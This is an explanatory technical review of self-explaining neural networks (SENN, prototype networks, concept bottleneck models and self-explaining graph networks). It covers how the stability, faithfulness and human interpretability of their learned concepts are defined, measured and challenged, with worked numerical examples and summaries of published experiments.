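# Stability and human interpretability of learned concepts in self-explaining neural networks

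## What a self-explaining network is, and what it means for its concepts to be stable

A self-explaining neural network computes its prediction from a small set of learned features and presents those same features as its explanation. For example, a bird classifier might score how closely a photograph resembles the head and wing bars of a known sparrow, then use those scores both to predict the species and to explain the prediction. Other names for these models include "self-interpretable", "ante-hoc", "inherently interpretable" and "explainable-by-design", which *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (Ji, Sun and colleagues, 2025) treats as synonyms. The learned features are usually called concepts, or prototypes when each one corresponds to a piece of the training data.

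A neural network turns an input, such as the pixel values of an image, into an output by passing it through layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by learned numbers (the weights), adds up the results and applies a simple nonlinear function. The output of an intermediate layer is a latent representation, a list of numbers that carry information about the input, though nobody has assigned a meaning to any of them. The weights start at random values, and training adjusts them in small steps to lower the loss, a number that measures how wrong the predictions are on the training data. The random seed is a number that fixes the starting values and the other chance events of training, such as the order of the examples. Two networks with the same design, data and loss but different seeds end up with different weights, and often with almost the same accuracy.

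Most explanation methods start with a trained network. LIME, a popular one, fits a simple model to the network's behaviour around a single input and uses that model's coefficients as the explanation. Such a post-hoc explanation is only an approximation, so it can seem sensible and still be wrong about the network. Self-explaining designs don't use a second model to explain the network.

### The main designs

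One design learns concepts and their importance together. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, started from linear regression, where people can read each coefficient as the contribution of one feature, and replaced both the features and the coefficients with neural networks. A concept encoder turns the input x into a few concept values h(x), a second network produces a relevance weight θ(x) for each of them, and the prediction is the sum of the products:

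f(x) = θ₁(x)h₁(x) + θ₂(x)h₂(x) + … + θₖ(x)hₖ(x)

A toy classifier might separate handwritten 0s from 1s using two concepts, a closed loop and a straight stroke. For one image, the explanation might consist of the concept values 0.9 and 0.1 and their relevance weights for the answer "0", 2 and −2. The loop contributes 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and the stroke contributes 0.1 × (−2) = −0.2, so the total of 1.6 favours "0". The training data doesn't label loops, so the network has to learn such a concept by itself.

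*This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced ProtoPNet, a network that instead classifies an image by comparing it with prototypes. For each prototype, it measures the similarity of the closest-matching image patch in latent space. It then computes a weighted sum of these scores for each class. Each prototype is the latent representation of a patch from a real training image, so a user can look at that patch. In one example, a photograph of a clay-colored sparrow scored 3.954 against a prototype of that species' head and 1.447 against a prototype of a Brewer's sparrow's head. Training requires only species labels, without annotations of parts such as heads or wings.

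In a concept bottleneck model, people choose the concepts before training. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained networks on knee X-rays that radiologists had graded for ten clinical features, such as bone spurs and narrowed joint space. The network first predicts these features, then computes the severity of arthritis from them alone. If a radiologist notices that a predicted bone spur is an artefact of the image, they can correct that value and the network will recompute the severity. The drawback is that each training example needs concept labels as well as an answer.

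Much of the evidence about retraining comes from self-explaining graph networks. These networks take a graph, such as a molecule with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges, select a subgraph as the explanation, and predict from that subgraph.

### Stable with respect to what?

Papers on self-explaining networks claim or measure "stability", but they use the word for at least three separate properties.

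Input stability means that a trained model should give similar explanations for similar inputs. If someone writes the same 0 with a slightly thicker pen, the loop concept should stay near 0.9 and its relevance weight near 2. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola include this kind of stability among their three requirements for explanations, and the survey by Ji and colleagues defines stability only in this sense. Researchers test it by changing the input slightly and comparing the explanations before and after. *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks* (Huang, Xue and colleagues, 2022) tests prototype networks by adding noise to photographs and counting how often a prototype still corresponds to the same part of the object.

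Run-to-run stability compares models trained with different seeds. For the digit classifier, it means that each run learns a loop concept and a stroke concept, in any order, and explains the same image in the same way. A test of input stability cannot measure this because it uses only one set of weights. Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2025) found in *Redundancy Undermines the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs* that self-explaining graph networks trained with different seeds often gave inconsistent explanations. For prototype networks, Nauta and Seifert (2023) pointed out in *The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers* that even a design with no deliberate randomness is subject to some during training, from the initial weights, data shuffling, software and hardware. They left it to future work to quantify how much this changes the explanations.

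A measure closely related to run-to-run stability also varies the training data. In *How Good is your Explanation?*, Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues (2020) split a dataset into several parts and, for each part, trained a model on all the others. For images that both models in a pair classified correctly, they measured the distance between the explanation from a model trained on the image and the explanation from a model that wasn't. A small average distance means that the explanation depends little on whether the image was in the training set. Their explanations were post-hoc heatmaps, so the results don't directly measure the stability of learned concepts. They also warned that this "algorithmic stability" is unrelated to the "stability" that other authors ascribe to an explanation.

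Self-consistency concerns one model and its own output. Tai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*, define it for graph networks that give every edge an importance score between 0 and 1. A network is self-consistent if it gives the same scores again when the graph is fed back in with each edge multiplied by its score. Real networks tend to give different scores, although the changes fall mostly on edges that the benchmark's annotations mark as unimportant. Tai, Liu and colleagues propose that scores change because the network computes each one partly from the surrounding edges, many of which the first pass has scaled down. They hypothesize that edges with some signal of their own keep their scores, while edges without one drift with their surroundings, and support this with correlations between the change in an edge's score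 and the changes around it.

"Consistency" is even more ambiguous. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) uses it to compare the labels of inputs that share an explanation, rather than to compare explanations. If "contains a zebra" explains the labels of two photographs, those labels should be the same. The textbook chapter *Properties of Explanations* uses "consistency" for comparisons between models and reserves "stability" for comparisons between inputs. The table lists the main usages alongside the terms used in the following sections.

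| Source | Meaning of "consistency" | Term used below |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | A prototype points to the same object part in different images | Part consistency |
| Nauta and Seifert | Identical inputs get identical explanations, whatever the seed or implementation | Run-to-run stability |
| *Properties of Explanations* | Different models with similar predictions get similar explanations | Run-to-run stability, if the models differ only in their seed |
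| Tai and colleagues | A model applied to its own explanation gives that explanation again | Self-consistency |
| Dasgupta and colleagues | Inputs with the same explanation get the same prediction | An aspect of faithfulness |
| Fel and colleagues | Models that contradict each other about an input explain it differently | None |

### Stable, faithful, meaningful

An explanation can be stable in all three senses and still be false or unintelligible. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction, and plausible if it convinces people. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that researchers do harm by conflating the two. In their worst case, a judge reads a prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that has little to do with how the model works.

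A self-explaining network produces its explanation as part of its computation. Jacovi and Goldberg reject the argument that this makes the explanation automatically faithful, holding that inherent interpretability is a claim that needs testing like any other. Nauta and Seifert later took roughly the view that prototype networks are faithful by design. They consider the reasoning correct by construction, so only whether the image patch shown really depicts the prototype needs checking.

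A self-explaining graph network can give an explanation that leaves out the features behind its prediction. *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which every graph contains red and blue nodes plus exactly one green and one violet node, and the label depends on whether blue nodes outnumber red ones. The green and violet nodes are useless for the task because every graph has them. Yet the part of the network that selects the explanation can count the red and blue nodes, then select the violet node if there are more blue nodes and the green node otherwise. The part that makes the prediction can then infer the label from the selected node's colour. The network is perfectly accurate and its prediction does depend on the explanation, but the explanation includes none of the red and blue nodes that determine the label.

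This has happened in experiments. On graphs built from images of handwritten digits, Azzolin and colleagues deliberately trained one type of network to give pieces of background as its explanation. Its accuracy was 93.8 percent, compared with 94.7 percent for the ordinary version. They also found that such explanations arose without any manipulation.

The example also helps distinguish faithfulness from stability. If we swap the roles of green and violet in both parts of the network, every prediction stays the same but every explanation flips, so two equally good training runs could give opposite explanations. A network can also be self-consistent without being faithful. Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self-Consistency Improves the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs* that self-consistency is intrinsically tied to faithfulness. This is reasonable in one direction, because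 if a subgraph contains everything that drove the decision, the network should select it again. But if we add a rule to the selecting part that a graph with a single node gets that node as its explanation, the network will reproduce its green and violet answers every time without revealing that it counts red and blue.

Whether a learned concept means something to people is a separate question, and people have to judge it. When Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola trained their network on handwritten digits, one concept counted strongly towards the prediction for both of the images they show. They looked at the training images with the highest values for that concept and wrote that it "seems to be associated with diagonal strokes", mostly from 7s. Researchers use the term grounding for this link between a learned concept and a meaning people can recognise. Here the link rests on two people's reading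 of a small grid of pictures, because the network outputs only a number for the concept.

The toy classifier shows that stable concepts aren't necessarily meaningful to people, and vice versa. Suppose its first concept is the amount of ink on forty pixels scattered over the image, and its second is the amount of ink on forty others. Every seed leads to the same two sets of pixels, and a thicker pen barely changes the values. The network is faithful and very stable, but a person who looks at the images with the highest values for either concept sees nothing they have in common. Now suppose instead that the first training run yields "closed loop" and "straight stroke", the second "empty centre" and "wide outline", and the third "curved left side" and "narrow shape". People can easily name all of these concepts, and the three networks may classify equally well. But the explanation "this is a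 0 because it has a closed loop" is true of only one of the networks, and someone who trained only that one has no way of knowing that other runs would yield different concepts.

How much instability across training runs matters depends on what the explanation is for. An auditor who wants to know whether a particular credit-scoring model relies on a protected attribute needs an explanation that is faithful to that model, even if another random seed would have produced a different one. *Properties of Explanations* similarly argues that if two models reach similar predictions from different features, their explanations should differ. Instability becomes a problem for the auditor when the company retrains the model on the same data and the audit no longer describes the model in use. For someone who wants to learn about the world, it is a problem from the start. A chemist might spend a year in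 the laboratory following up a network's explanation of which part of a molecule makes it toxic. If another seed would have pointed to a different part, the chemist has learned about one training run rather than about chemistry.

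## Learning concepts and their weights together: the SENN architecture

The self-explaining neural network (SENN) of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola leaves more to training than the other main designs. A concept bottleneck model uses concepts that people choose in advance, and ProtoPNet requires each concept to correspond to a patch of a real image. SENN has neither constraint, so it needs no annotations beyond the ordinary labels, but it offers few guarantees about what its concepts will represent.

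### From linear regression to a self-explaining network

Linear regression predicts with a weighted sum, f(x) = θ₀ + θ₁x₁ + … + θₙxₙ. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola name three properties that make such a model interpretable. The inputs are measured quantities, such as a patient's age and blood pressure. Each coefficient gives the size and direction of one input's effect. The effects are added together, so a reader can examine each one separately. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola build SENN by making this model more flexible in stages while trying to keep all three properties.

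The first change lets the coefficients depend on the input. A neural network computes θ(x), and the prediction becomes θ₁(x)x₁ + … + θₙ(x)xₙ, leaving out the constant. High blood pressure can then count for more in an older patient than in a younger one. Without further restrictions, this model is as hard to interpret as any other neural network. It could give blood pressure a coefficient of 3 for one patient and −5 for another who is nearly identical, and then a doctor couldn't use the 3 to work out how a slightly lower blood pressure would change the prediction. The coefficients therefore have to change slowly with the input, so that around any one patient the model should behave like an ordinary linear regression.

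A coefficient for a single pixel means little to a person, so the model computes k concept values h(x) and weights those instead of the raw inputs. The paper allows many kinds of h, including sums over groups of inputs, expert-designed feature detectors, distances to prototypes, and encoders that learn features from data. Setting h(x) = x brings back the raw inputs.

Finally, a general aggregation function g takes the place of the sum:

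f(x) = g(θ₁(x)h₁(x), …, θₖ(x)hₖ(x))

A model of this form counts as self-explaining if it has five properties:

1. g is monotone and completely additively separable, so each product θᵢ(x)hᵢ(x) affects the output without interacting with the others.
2. ∂g/∂zᵢ ≥ 0 for each product zᵢ = θᵢ(x)hᵢ(x), so a larger contribution from a concept never lowers the output.
3. θ is "locally difference bounded" by h. For every input x₀ there are a distance δ > 0 and a number L such that ‖θ(x) − θ(x₀)‖ ≤ L‖h(x) − h(x₀)‖ for all x closer to x₀ than δ.
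4. Each hᵢ(x) is an interpretable representation of x.
5. k is small.

The explanation of a prediction is the list of pairs (hᵢ(x), θᵢ(x)). A plain sum for g satisfies the two conditions on g, and training can encourage the bound on θ. But the definition assumes that the concepts are interpretable, and the paper leaves it to each application to decide which concepts are adequate.

### One prediction in numbers

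When there are several possible answers, the network computes a separate set of relevance weights for each. In the toy classifier for handwritten 0s and 1s, the concept values are 0.9 for "closed loop" and 0.1 for "straight stroke". The weights for the answer "0" are 2 and −2, as before, and the weights for "1" might be −1.5 and 2.5.

| Answer | Loop | Stroke | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "0" | 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 | −2 × 0.1 = −0.2 | 1.6 |
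| "1" | −1.5 × 0.9 = −1.35 | 2.5 × 0.1 = 0.25 | −1.1 |

Applying softmax to the scores gives "0" a probability of e^1.6 / (e^1.6 + e^−1.1), or about 0.94. A weight on its own can mislead, because each concept contributes its value multiplied by its weight. If the value is negative, a positive weight counts against the answer.

We can also remove a concept exactly by setting its weights to zero. Without the loop, the scores are −0.2 and 0.25, and the probability of "0" drops to 0.39. To test faithfulness, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola remove concepts this way, record how far the probability of the predicted class falls, and check whether the drops correlate with the relevance weights. The test is less exact for an ordinary image classifier, where removing a feature means painting over pixels with black or an average grey.

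### How training shapes the concepts

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola want learned concepts to have fidelity (they preserve the relevant information in the input), diversity (a few non-overlapping concepts suffice to describe an input) and grounding (people understand them immediately).

For fidelity, they make the concept encoder one half of an autoencoder. A second network, the decoder, tries to rebuild the input from the concept values alone, and training reduces the difference between the input x and the reconstruction x̂. If the decoder has to redraw a handwritten digit from a handful of numbers, those numbers must capture the main ways in which digits differ. For diversity, they add a sparsity penalty, which favours encodings in which only a few concepts are active for any given input. The complete training loss is

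L_y(f(x), y) + λL_θ(f) + ξL_h(x, x̂)

where L_y measures classification errors, L_h covers the concepts, and L_θ is a robustness loss that keeps the relevance weights steady. The numbers λ and ξ set the strength of the two penalties. Training adjusts the encoder, the decoder and the network for θ together.

None of these loss terms rewards grounding, which depends on people interpreting each concept after training from a grid of its highest-scoring examples. The loss is no higher when the pictures in a grid have nothing in common that a person would notice. The paper leaves two alternatives to these grids for future work: synthesising an input that activates only one concept, and displaying the encoder's learned filters.

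### The robustness loss

The robustness loss turns the wish for slowly changing weights into something a computer can minimise. Imagine that near some input x₀ the relevance weights really were constants. The prediction would then depend on x only through the concept values z = h(x), and its slope with respect to each concept would equal that concept's weight: ∇_z f = θ(x₀). The chain rule connects this slope to the slope with respect to the raw input:

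∇ₓf = ∇_z f · Jₓʰ

Here Jₓʰ is the Jacobian of h, a table that lists how fast each concept value changes with each input value. It is hard to enforce ∇_z f = θ directly, so Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola substitute θ(x) for ∇_z f and penalise the amount by which the equation fails:

L_θ = ‖∇ₓf(x) − θ(x)ᵀJₓʰ(x)‖

Standard software can compute every part of this penalty. *Self-Explaining Neural Networks Revisited*, a blog post proposing an extension of SENN, explains that the penalty is high when the slope of the whole network differs greatly from its slope with the relevance weights frozen.

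If g is a sum, the product rule shows exactly what is left over. The slope of θ(x)ᵀh(x) has two parts, θᵀJₓʰ from changes in the concept values and hᵀJₓᶿ from changes in the weights. Subtracting the former leaves

L_θ = ‖h(x)ᵀJₓᶿ(x)‖

The penalty measures how much of the prediction's change comes from changes in the weights. If every concept always equaled 1, only the weights would vary with the input. The network's explanations would be worthless, and its penalty would equal the norm of the prediction's full gradient, ‖∇ₓf‖. To lower the penalty without flattening the prediction, training has to make more of the prediction's change come from the concepts.

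The penalty can also miss changes in the weights. A concept whose value is 0 adds nothing to the penalty, however fast its weight changes, and the changes in two weights can cancel each other out. More seriously, Jₓʰ drops out of the formula, so the penalty doesn't limit how fast the concept values themselves change.

### Putting a number on stability

To check whether the weights really are steady, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola look for the worst case near each input:

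L̂(x) = the maximum of ‖θ(x) − θ(x′)‖ / ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ over all x′ within a distance ε of x

This is a local Lipschitz estimate, named after the Lipschitz condition, which requires that a function's output never change more than L times as much as its input. The estimate is local because nobody expects two very different inputs to have the same explanation. A companion workshop paper, *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018), used the same ratio for post-hoc methods, with the raw inputs x and x′ in the denominator.

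Suppose a slightly thicker pen changes the concept values of our 0 from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.84, 0.18) and its weights from (2, −2) to (2.3, −2.4). The weights have moved by √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5 and the concepts by √(0.06² + 0.08²) = 0.1, so the ratio is 5. L̂ is the maximum of this ratio over the neighbourhood, so it is at least 5, and a thorough search might find a larger value.

The workshop paper concedes that no value of the estimate is ideal in general and uses it only to compare methods. Even these comparisons require care, because the ratio depends on the scale of the concepts. If we multiply every concept value by ten and divide every weight by ten, all predictions and the robustness loss stay the same. But the weights now move by 0.05 and the concepts by 1, so the ratio falls from 5 to 0.05, and the network looks a hundred times more stable even though only the units have changed.

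### The 2018 results

On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, SENN reached 99.11 percent accuracy with no robustness penalty (λ = 0) and 98.7 percent with the strongest one tried (λ = 1). On COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants with risk scores from a proprietary algorithm, it reached 82.02 percent, compared with 78.54 percent for logistic regression. Some people in the COMPAS data have identical features but different labels, which limited the accuracy of both models. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, SENN reached 78.56 percent. The paper calls this on par for networks of that size, but the best image classifiers of the time were above 95 percent.

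The CIFAR-10 concepts are characterised by dominant colours and patterns, such as vertical stripes. One explanation based on them was still useful. When the network misclassified a deer as a ship, the concept values suggested that the blue background was responsible.

The main argument for SENN was the stability of its explanations. Adding faint noise to an image of a digit changed the classifier's probability by at most 0.0001, yet the post-hoc explanations visibly shifted. The workshop paper has an even starker example, in which the probability for a photograph of a bull mastiff went from 0.7308 to 0.7307 but the heatmap of important pixels changed greatly. Across several datasets, SENN had much lower Lipschitz estimates than LIME, SHAP (another popular post-hoc method) and the other methods tested. Training with the robustness penalty also gave more consistent explanations than training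 without it for two COMPAS defendants who differed only in whether the data listed them as African American.

Only some of these results concern learned concepts. For COMPAS and the other tabular datasets, the researchers set h(x) = x, so those results are about weights on raw inputs. Where SENN did learn its concepts, its stability estimate had concept distances in the denominator, while the rival methods' estimates had input distances, so the numbers aren't in the same units. However, one difference in procedure worked against SENN. The researchers could search for its worst case by following gradients, but for LIME they could run only 40 evaluations per input, and a weaker search tends to make a method look more stable than it is.

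### An attempt to reproduce the results

In *Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, Elbaghdadi, Hussain and colleagues rebuilt SENN from scratch, partly because the public code seemed to contain a major bug. They report accuracies similar to the original paper's, and their code repository lists 98.9 percent on MNIST and 80.9 percent on COMPAS. They point out that both datasets are too easy to show that SENN can compete with the best black-box models. They also found that strengthening the robustness penalty lowered accuracy significantly more than in the original paper.

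The explanations were the main disappointment. The group struggled to find any example whose explanation made sense, and when they did find one, it wasn't representative of the rest. This is their own informal judgement, and they say it would be too harsh to call the original results invalid. But the original evidence that the concepts were understandable was also informal, consisting of the researchers' own comments on a few examples. The second group looked at many more examples and mostly failed to make sense of them, which is a serious problem for the claim.

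Elbaghdadi and colleagues attribute part of the problem to how SENN displays its concepts. They argue that showing the examples with the highest values is arbitrary, since one could equally show those with the lowest, which might give the viewer a different idea of the same concept. Suppose the top examples are all thick, round 0s. The concept could be thickness, roundness or a blend of the two. Thickness seems the better guess if the lowest examples are thin 0s, and roundness if they are thick 1s, but the usual grid doesn't show them. Sparsity doesn't prevent blends either, because it limits how many concepts are active at once, not how many features each active concept can mix.

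DiSENN, a proposed alternative to SENN, replaces the autoencoder with a β-VAE. A variational autoencoder (VAE) encodes each image as a probability distribution over concept values rather than a single point. A penalty, weighted by β, pulls these distributions towards a standard normal distribution with independent dimensions. This is meant to make each concept capture one independent way in which the images vary, such as the width or slant of a digit. The β-VAE also allows for a better display of each concept. The decoder can draw a series of images in which one concept's value changes while the others stay fixed, so the viewer sees a digit gradually grow wider or tilt over instead of a grid of extreme examples.

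In one of their explanations for a 7, a row starts with a round blob that opens at the left to form a 7, then becomes a diagonal stroke. This concept counted for "7" and against "5", which seems reasonable. But two of the concepts in the same explanation still overlapped, and the group concluded that the problem was smaller but not solved. A larger β won't reliably solve it either, because a network trained only on unlabelled data isn't guaranteed to separate the underlying factors.

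### Steady weights on unsteady concepts

Neither the robustness loss nor the Lipschitz estimate measures how fast h changes. The estimate divides the change in the weights by the change in h, so it gets smaller if a tiny change to the image changes the concept values a lot but barely changes the weights. A network with very unstable concepts can therefore score well on this measure.

Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019), in *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, showed that the gap matters in practice. They trained a SENN with twelve concepts on handwritten digits, then searched for small changes to an image that would move its concept values towards those of a different digit without changing the predicted label. In their main example, the altered image still looks like a 9 and the network still classifies it as one, but its concept values are close to those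 of a 2. The relevance weights hardly moved, which surprised Zheng and colleagues, who had expected them to respond as if the image were a 2. One likely reason is that a separate network computes the weights from the image, so changes tailored to the concept encoder needn't affect it.

The 9 was typical of the test set. Altered images tended to have concept values closer to those of some image of a wrong digit than unaltered images had to those of their nearest neighbour of the same digit. This happened even though the alterations could target only 100 randomly chosen images, while the nearest neighbours were drawn from the whole test set.

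Their other target was PrototypeDL, an early network that classifies a digit by its distances to 15 learned prototypes. Its concepts are those distances, and its weights are fixed after training. Because the weights don't change between inputs, the numerator of the Lipschitz estimate is always 0 and the network gets a perfect score everywhere. But a small alteration to one image of a 2 still made the explanation misleading. Before the alteration, the nearest prototype was also a 2, at a distance of 0.23. Afterward, the nearest prototype was a 0, at a distance of 0.94, while the closer of the two prototypes of a 2 was 1.12 away. The network still predicted "2", even though its explanation showed the image as most similar to a 0.

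An alteration can change the explanation without changing the label. Suppose two concepts, "closed loop" and "wide outline", both have a constant weight of 2 for the answer "0". An image with the values 0.8 and 0.1 scores 2 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.1 = 1.8. If an alteration swaps the values, the score is still 1.8 and L̂ is still 0, but the explanation changes from "it has a closed loop" to "it has a wide outline".

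These are worst cases found by deliberate search, and they don't show that an ordinary difference in handwriting would greatly change the concept values. Among unaltered images, those of the same digit had more similar concept values than those of different digits. The result is more worrying when someone has a motive to manipulate an explanation, such as a company that wants an auditor to see a harmless reason for a decision.

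Zheng and colleagues suggest training the concept encoder on altered images, or adding a Lipschitz condition on h with respect to x. Günther, Höhn and Schnuck tried something close to the Lipschitz condition in *Exploring Siamese Networks for Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, the sequel to the blog post on the robustness loss. They first repeated the distance test on an ordinary SENN with 98.89 percent accuracy on MNIST, using a somewhat smaller limit on the alterations, and found much the same weakness. Their version penalises the slope of the concept encoder and also trains it to put images of the same digit close together and images of different digits far apart. It reached 99.03 percent accuracy, and alterations rarely moved an image's concepts to those of another digit. But training with the digit labels in this way pushes the concepts towards encoding the digit itself, and such concepts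 explain little about why the network chose that digit.

### SENN in 2025 and 2026

In *Intrinsic Explanation Stability under Adversarial Perturbations in Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, Georgiades, Ioannou and colleagues (2026) tried to change the prediction and observed the effect on the explanation, whereas Zheng and colleagues tried to change the explanation while keeping the prediction fixed. Georgiades and colleagues turned the first 1,024 bytes of each of 38,887 program files from the firmware of internet-connected devices into a small greyscale image. They then trained a SENN with eight concepts to tell harmless files from malware and "hackware" (security tools that aren't necessarily malicious).

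The network was 99.38 percent accurate on unaltered files, but a model that always answered "harmless" would have scored 97.91 percent, because that share of the files was harmless. Changes of at most 4 on the 0-to-255 byte scale cut the network's accuracy to about 10 percent with the simplest attack and about 3 percent with two stronger ones. The researchers compared explanations before and after the changes using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Under one of the stronger attacks, the similarity was 0.978 for the concept values, 0.992 for the relevance weights and 0.957 for their products.

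Georgiades and colleagues interpret this as showing that the concepts are stable but the decision is vulnerable, and they place the weakness in the step that combines concepts and weights. However, that step is just multiplication and addition. If the answer changes, the concepts or the weights must have changed, and a high cosine similarity only means that the change was small compared with their overall size. Suppose that an answer depends on which of two concept values is larger. Going from (1, 0.95) to (0.95, 1) reverses the answer, even though the cosine similarity is 0.999. The study also doesn't report how similar the concept values of two unrelated files are. If that similarity is around 0.95 too, the stability scores are very weak evidence that the concepts are stable.

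The study's controls are more informative than its headline numbers. Removing the most important concept for each file reduced accuracy from 99.38 to 7.92 percent, while removing the least important one left it at 98.29 percent, so the network depends on the concepts it ranks highly. The internal features of an ordinary convolutional network of the same size were at least as stable (0.990), and that network kept 46 percent of its accuracy under the attack that left SENN with 3 percent. SENN's explanations, when projected back onto the input bytes, were less stable than those of two post-hoc methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, the reverse of the 2018 ranking. The study doesn't test the robustness penalty, because the researchers trained with λ = 0. They also used only one dataset and one random seed, so the results don't show whether another training run would have produced the same eight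 concepts.

Other recent work keeps the changing weights but does not learn the concepts. Nowosadko, Ruggeri and Terra (2025), in *Self-Explaining Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Network Resource Allocation*, used a SENN to decide which base stations a phone should connect to. The network learned by trial and error, with connection quality as its reward. Each of its 13 inputs, such as the signal strength of a station, served as its own concept, so the researchers avoided what they call "often dubious concept explanations". In a small simulation with three phones and three stations, the SENN earned an average reward of 1.805, compared with 1.803 for an ordinary deep network and 1.428 for the best rule-based method. Rewards fell as λ grew. The researchers say their main limitation is that the quality of the explanations depends on λ, which has to be found by experiment.

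Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026), in *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, argue against learned concepts in general terms. They observe that the last layer of an ordinary network already computes a weighted sum of learned features, with constant weights. SENN replaces those constants with the output of another neural network, so it multiplies the outputs of two black boxes where the ordinary network has one, and they question what this adds. They don't address the fact that SENN's list of concepts is meant to be short, but a short list does not make the individual concepts interpretable.

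One solution is to simplify the weights. Norrenbrock and colleagues (2024), in *Q-SENN*, allow only three relations between a feature and a class (positive, negative or neutral) and use about five features per class. Lobet and Chiaromonte's PiNets instead keep weights that vary with the input, but apply them to features that the user specifies, such as the pixels themselves. This avoids the question of what a concept means, but doesn't guarantee a sensible explanation. In a test of detecting whether an image contained a triangle, a PiNet with a poorly chosen component for producing the weights classified the images accurately, but its weights located the triangles hardly better than chance. With the same kind of training, a component better suited to images produced weights that did mark the triangles.

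## Learning prototypes and comparing inputs with them

A prototype network can show each of its concepts as an image. A viewer can then judge how closely the prototype resembles the matching part of the input, instead of guessing what a number represents.

*Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2017) introduced PrototypeDL, the whole-image network whose explanations Zheng and colleagues later manipulated. Its encoder compresses a handwritten digit from 784 pixel values to a code of 40 numbers. Each prototype is also a list of 40 numbers, and the network classifies the digit using a weighted sum of the squared distances between its code and the prototypes. A decoder turns the prototypes back into images for people to look at. One term in the training loss pulls each prototype towards at least one training image, so that it decodes to something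 realistic, and another pulls each training image towards at least one prototype. The network reached 99.22 percent accuracy on MNIST, compared with 99.23 percent for an ordinary convolutional network of similar design.

The method doesn't work well on photographs. Chen and colleagues point out that the decoder fails to produce realistic prototypes for natural images, and that comparing whole images doesn't allow different parts of an object to match different prototypes. ProtoPNet has no decoder and compares patches instead of whole images.

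### How ProtoPNet scores an image

ProtoPNet's main test was CUB-200-2011, a dataset of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. The network begins with a backbone, the feature-extracting layers of an image classifier already trained on a large collection of photographs. The backbone turns a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels into a 7 × 7 grid called a feature map. Each of the 49 positions holds a latent patch, a list of 128, 256 or 512 numbers depending on the version. A prototype is a list of the same length. Each species has ten prototypes, for a total of 2,000.

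For each prototype, the network computes the squared distance d to every latent patch and converts it into a similarity:

similarity = log((d + 1) / (d + ε))

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. With ε = 0.0001, a close patch with d = 0.1 gets a similarity of log(1.1 / 0.1001), or about 2.40, and a far one with d = 2 gets log(3 / 2.0001), or about 0.41. A perfect match, with d = 0, gets the maximum of about 9.21. The formula strongly favours very close matches. Reducing d from 2 to 1 adds only 0.29, while reducing it from 0.1 to 0.01 adds 2.2.

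The 49 similarities show where in the photograph the prototype matches, and the network can enlarge them into a heatmap. But it uses only the highest similarity for the prediction, so a high score means that the image contains something close to the prototype, regardless of where or how often it appears.

The last layer computes a weighted sum of the 2,000 scores for each species. At the start of training, each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own species and −0.5 for every other species. The clay-colored sparrow scored 3.954 against its own species' head and 1.447 against a Brewer's sparrow's head. If these were the only two prototypes, its total for clay-colored sparrow would be 3.954 − 0.5 × 1.447 = 3.23, and its total for Brewer's sparrow would be 1.447 − 0.5 × 3.954 = −0.53.

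This design reduces accuracy only slightly. Chen and colleagues tested ProtoPNet with six backbones on cropped photographs, and its accuracy ranged from 76.1 to 80.2 percent. It was at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the same backbone without prototypes, and with two of the six it was more accurate.

### Three stages of training

In the first stage, training adjusts the backbone and the prototypes but leaves the last layer at its starting weights. The loss is

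classification error + λ₁ · Clst + λ₂ · Sep

where λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of two extra terms. The cluster term, Clst, takes the smallest squared distance between any patch of an image and any prototype of the image's own class, then averages this over the training images. The separation term, Sep, does the same with the prototypes of all other classes and reverses the sign. Suppose a photograph of a sparrow has a patch at a squared distance of 0.1 from one of its own species' prototypes, and comes no closer than 2 to any other species' prototypes. It contributes 0.1 to Clst and −2 to Sep. Training lowers the loss by shrinking the 0.1 and increasing the 2.

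Both terms depend only on the closest prototype. If one of the sparrow's ten prototypes matches the head in every photograph of the species, Clst is low even if the other nine are near copies of it. The loss does not directly reward differences among the ten prototypes.

The second stage is projection. For each prototype p, the algorithm searches all the training images of that prototype's class for the nearest latent patch z, and replaces p with it:

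p ← the z that minimises ‖z − p‖

The third stage adjusts the last layer while everything else stays fixed. A penalty pushes the weights between each prototype and the species it doesn't belong to from −0.5 towards 0. Chen and colleagues use this penalty to avoid explanations by elimination, in which the network assigns a bird to one species because it doesn't resemble another. Training can repeat the three stages.

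### What projection guarantees

Because of projection, the software can show each prototype as part of a real photograph. It enlarges the prototype's heatmap for that photograph and draws the smallest rectangle containing the top 5 percent of values. Users don't have to rely on a decoder's reconstruction or work out what an abstract point in latent space might look like.

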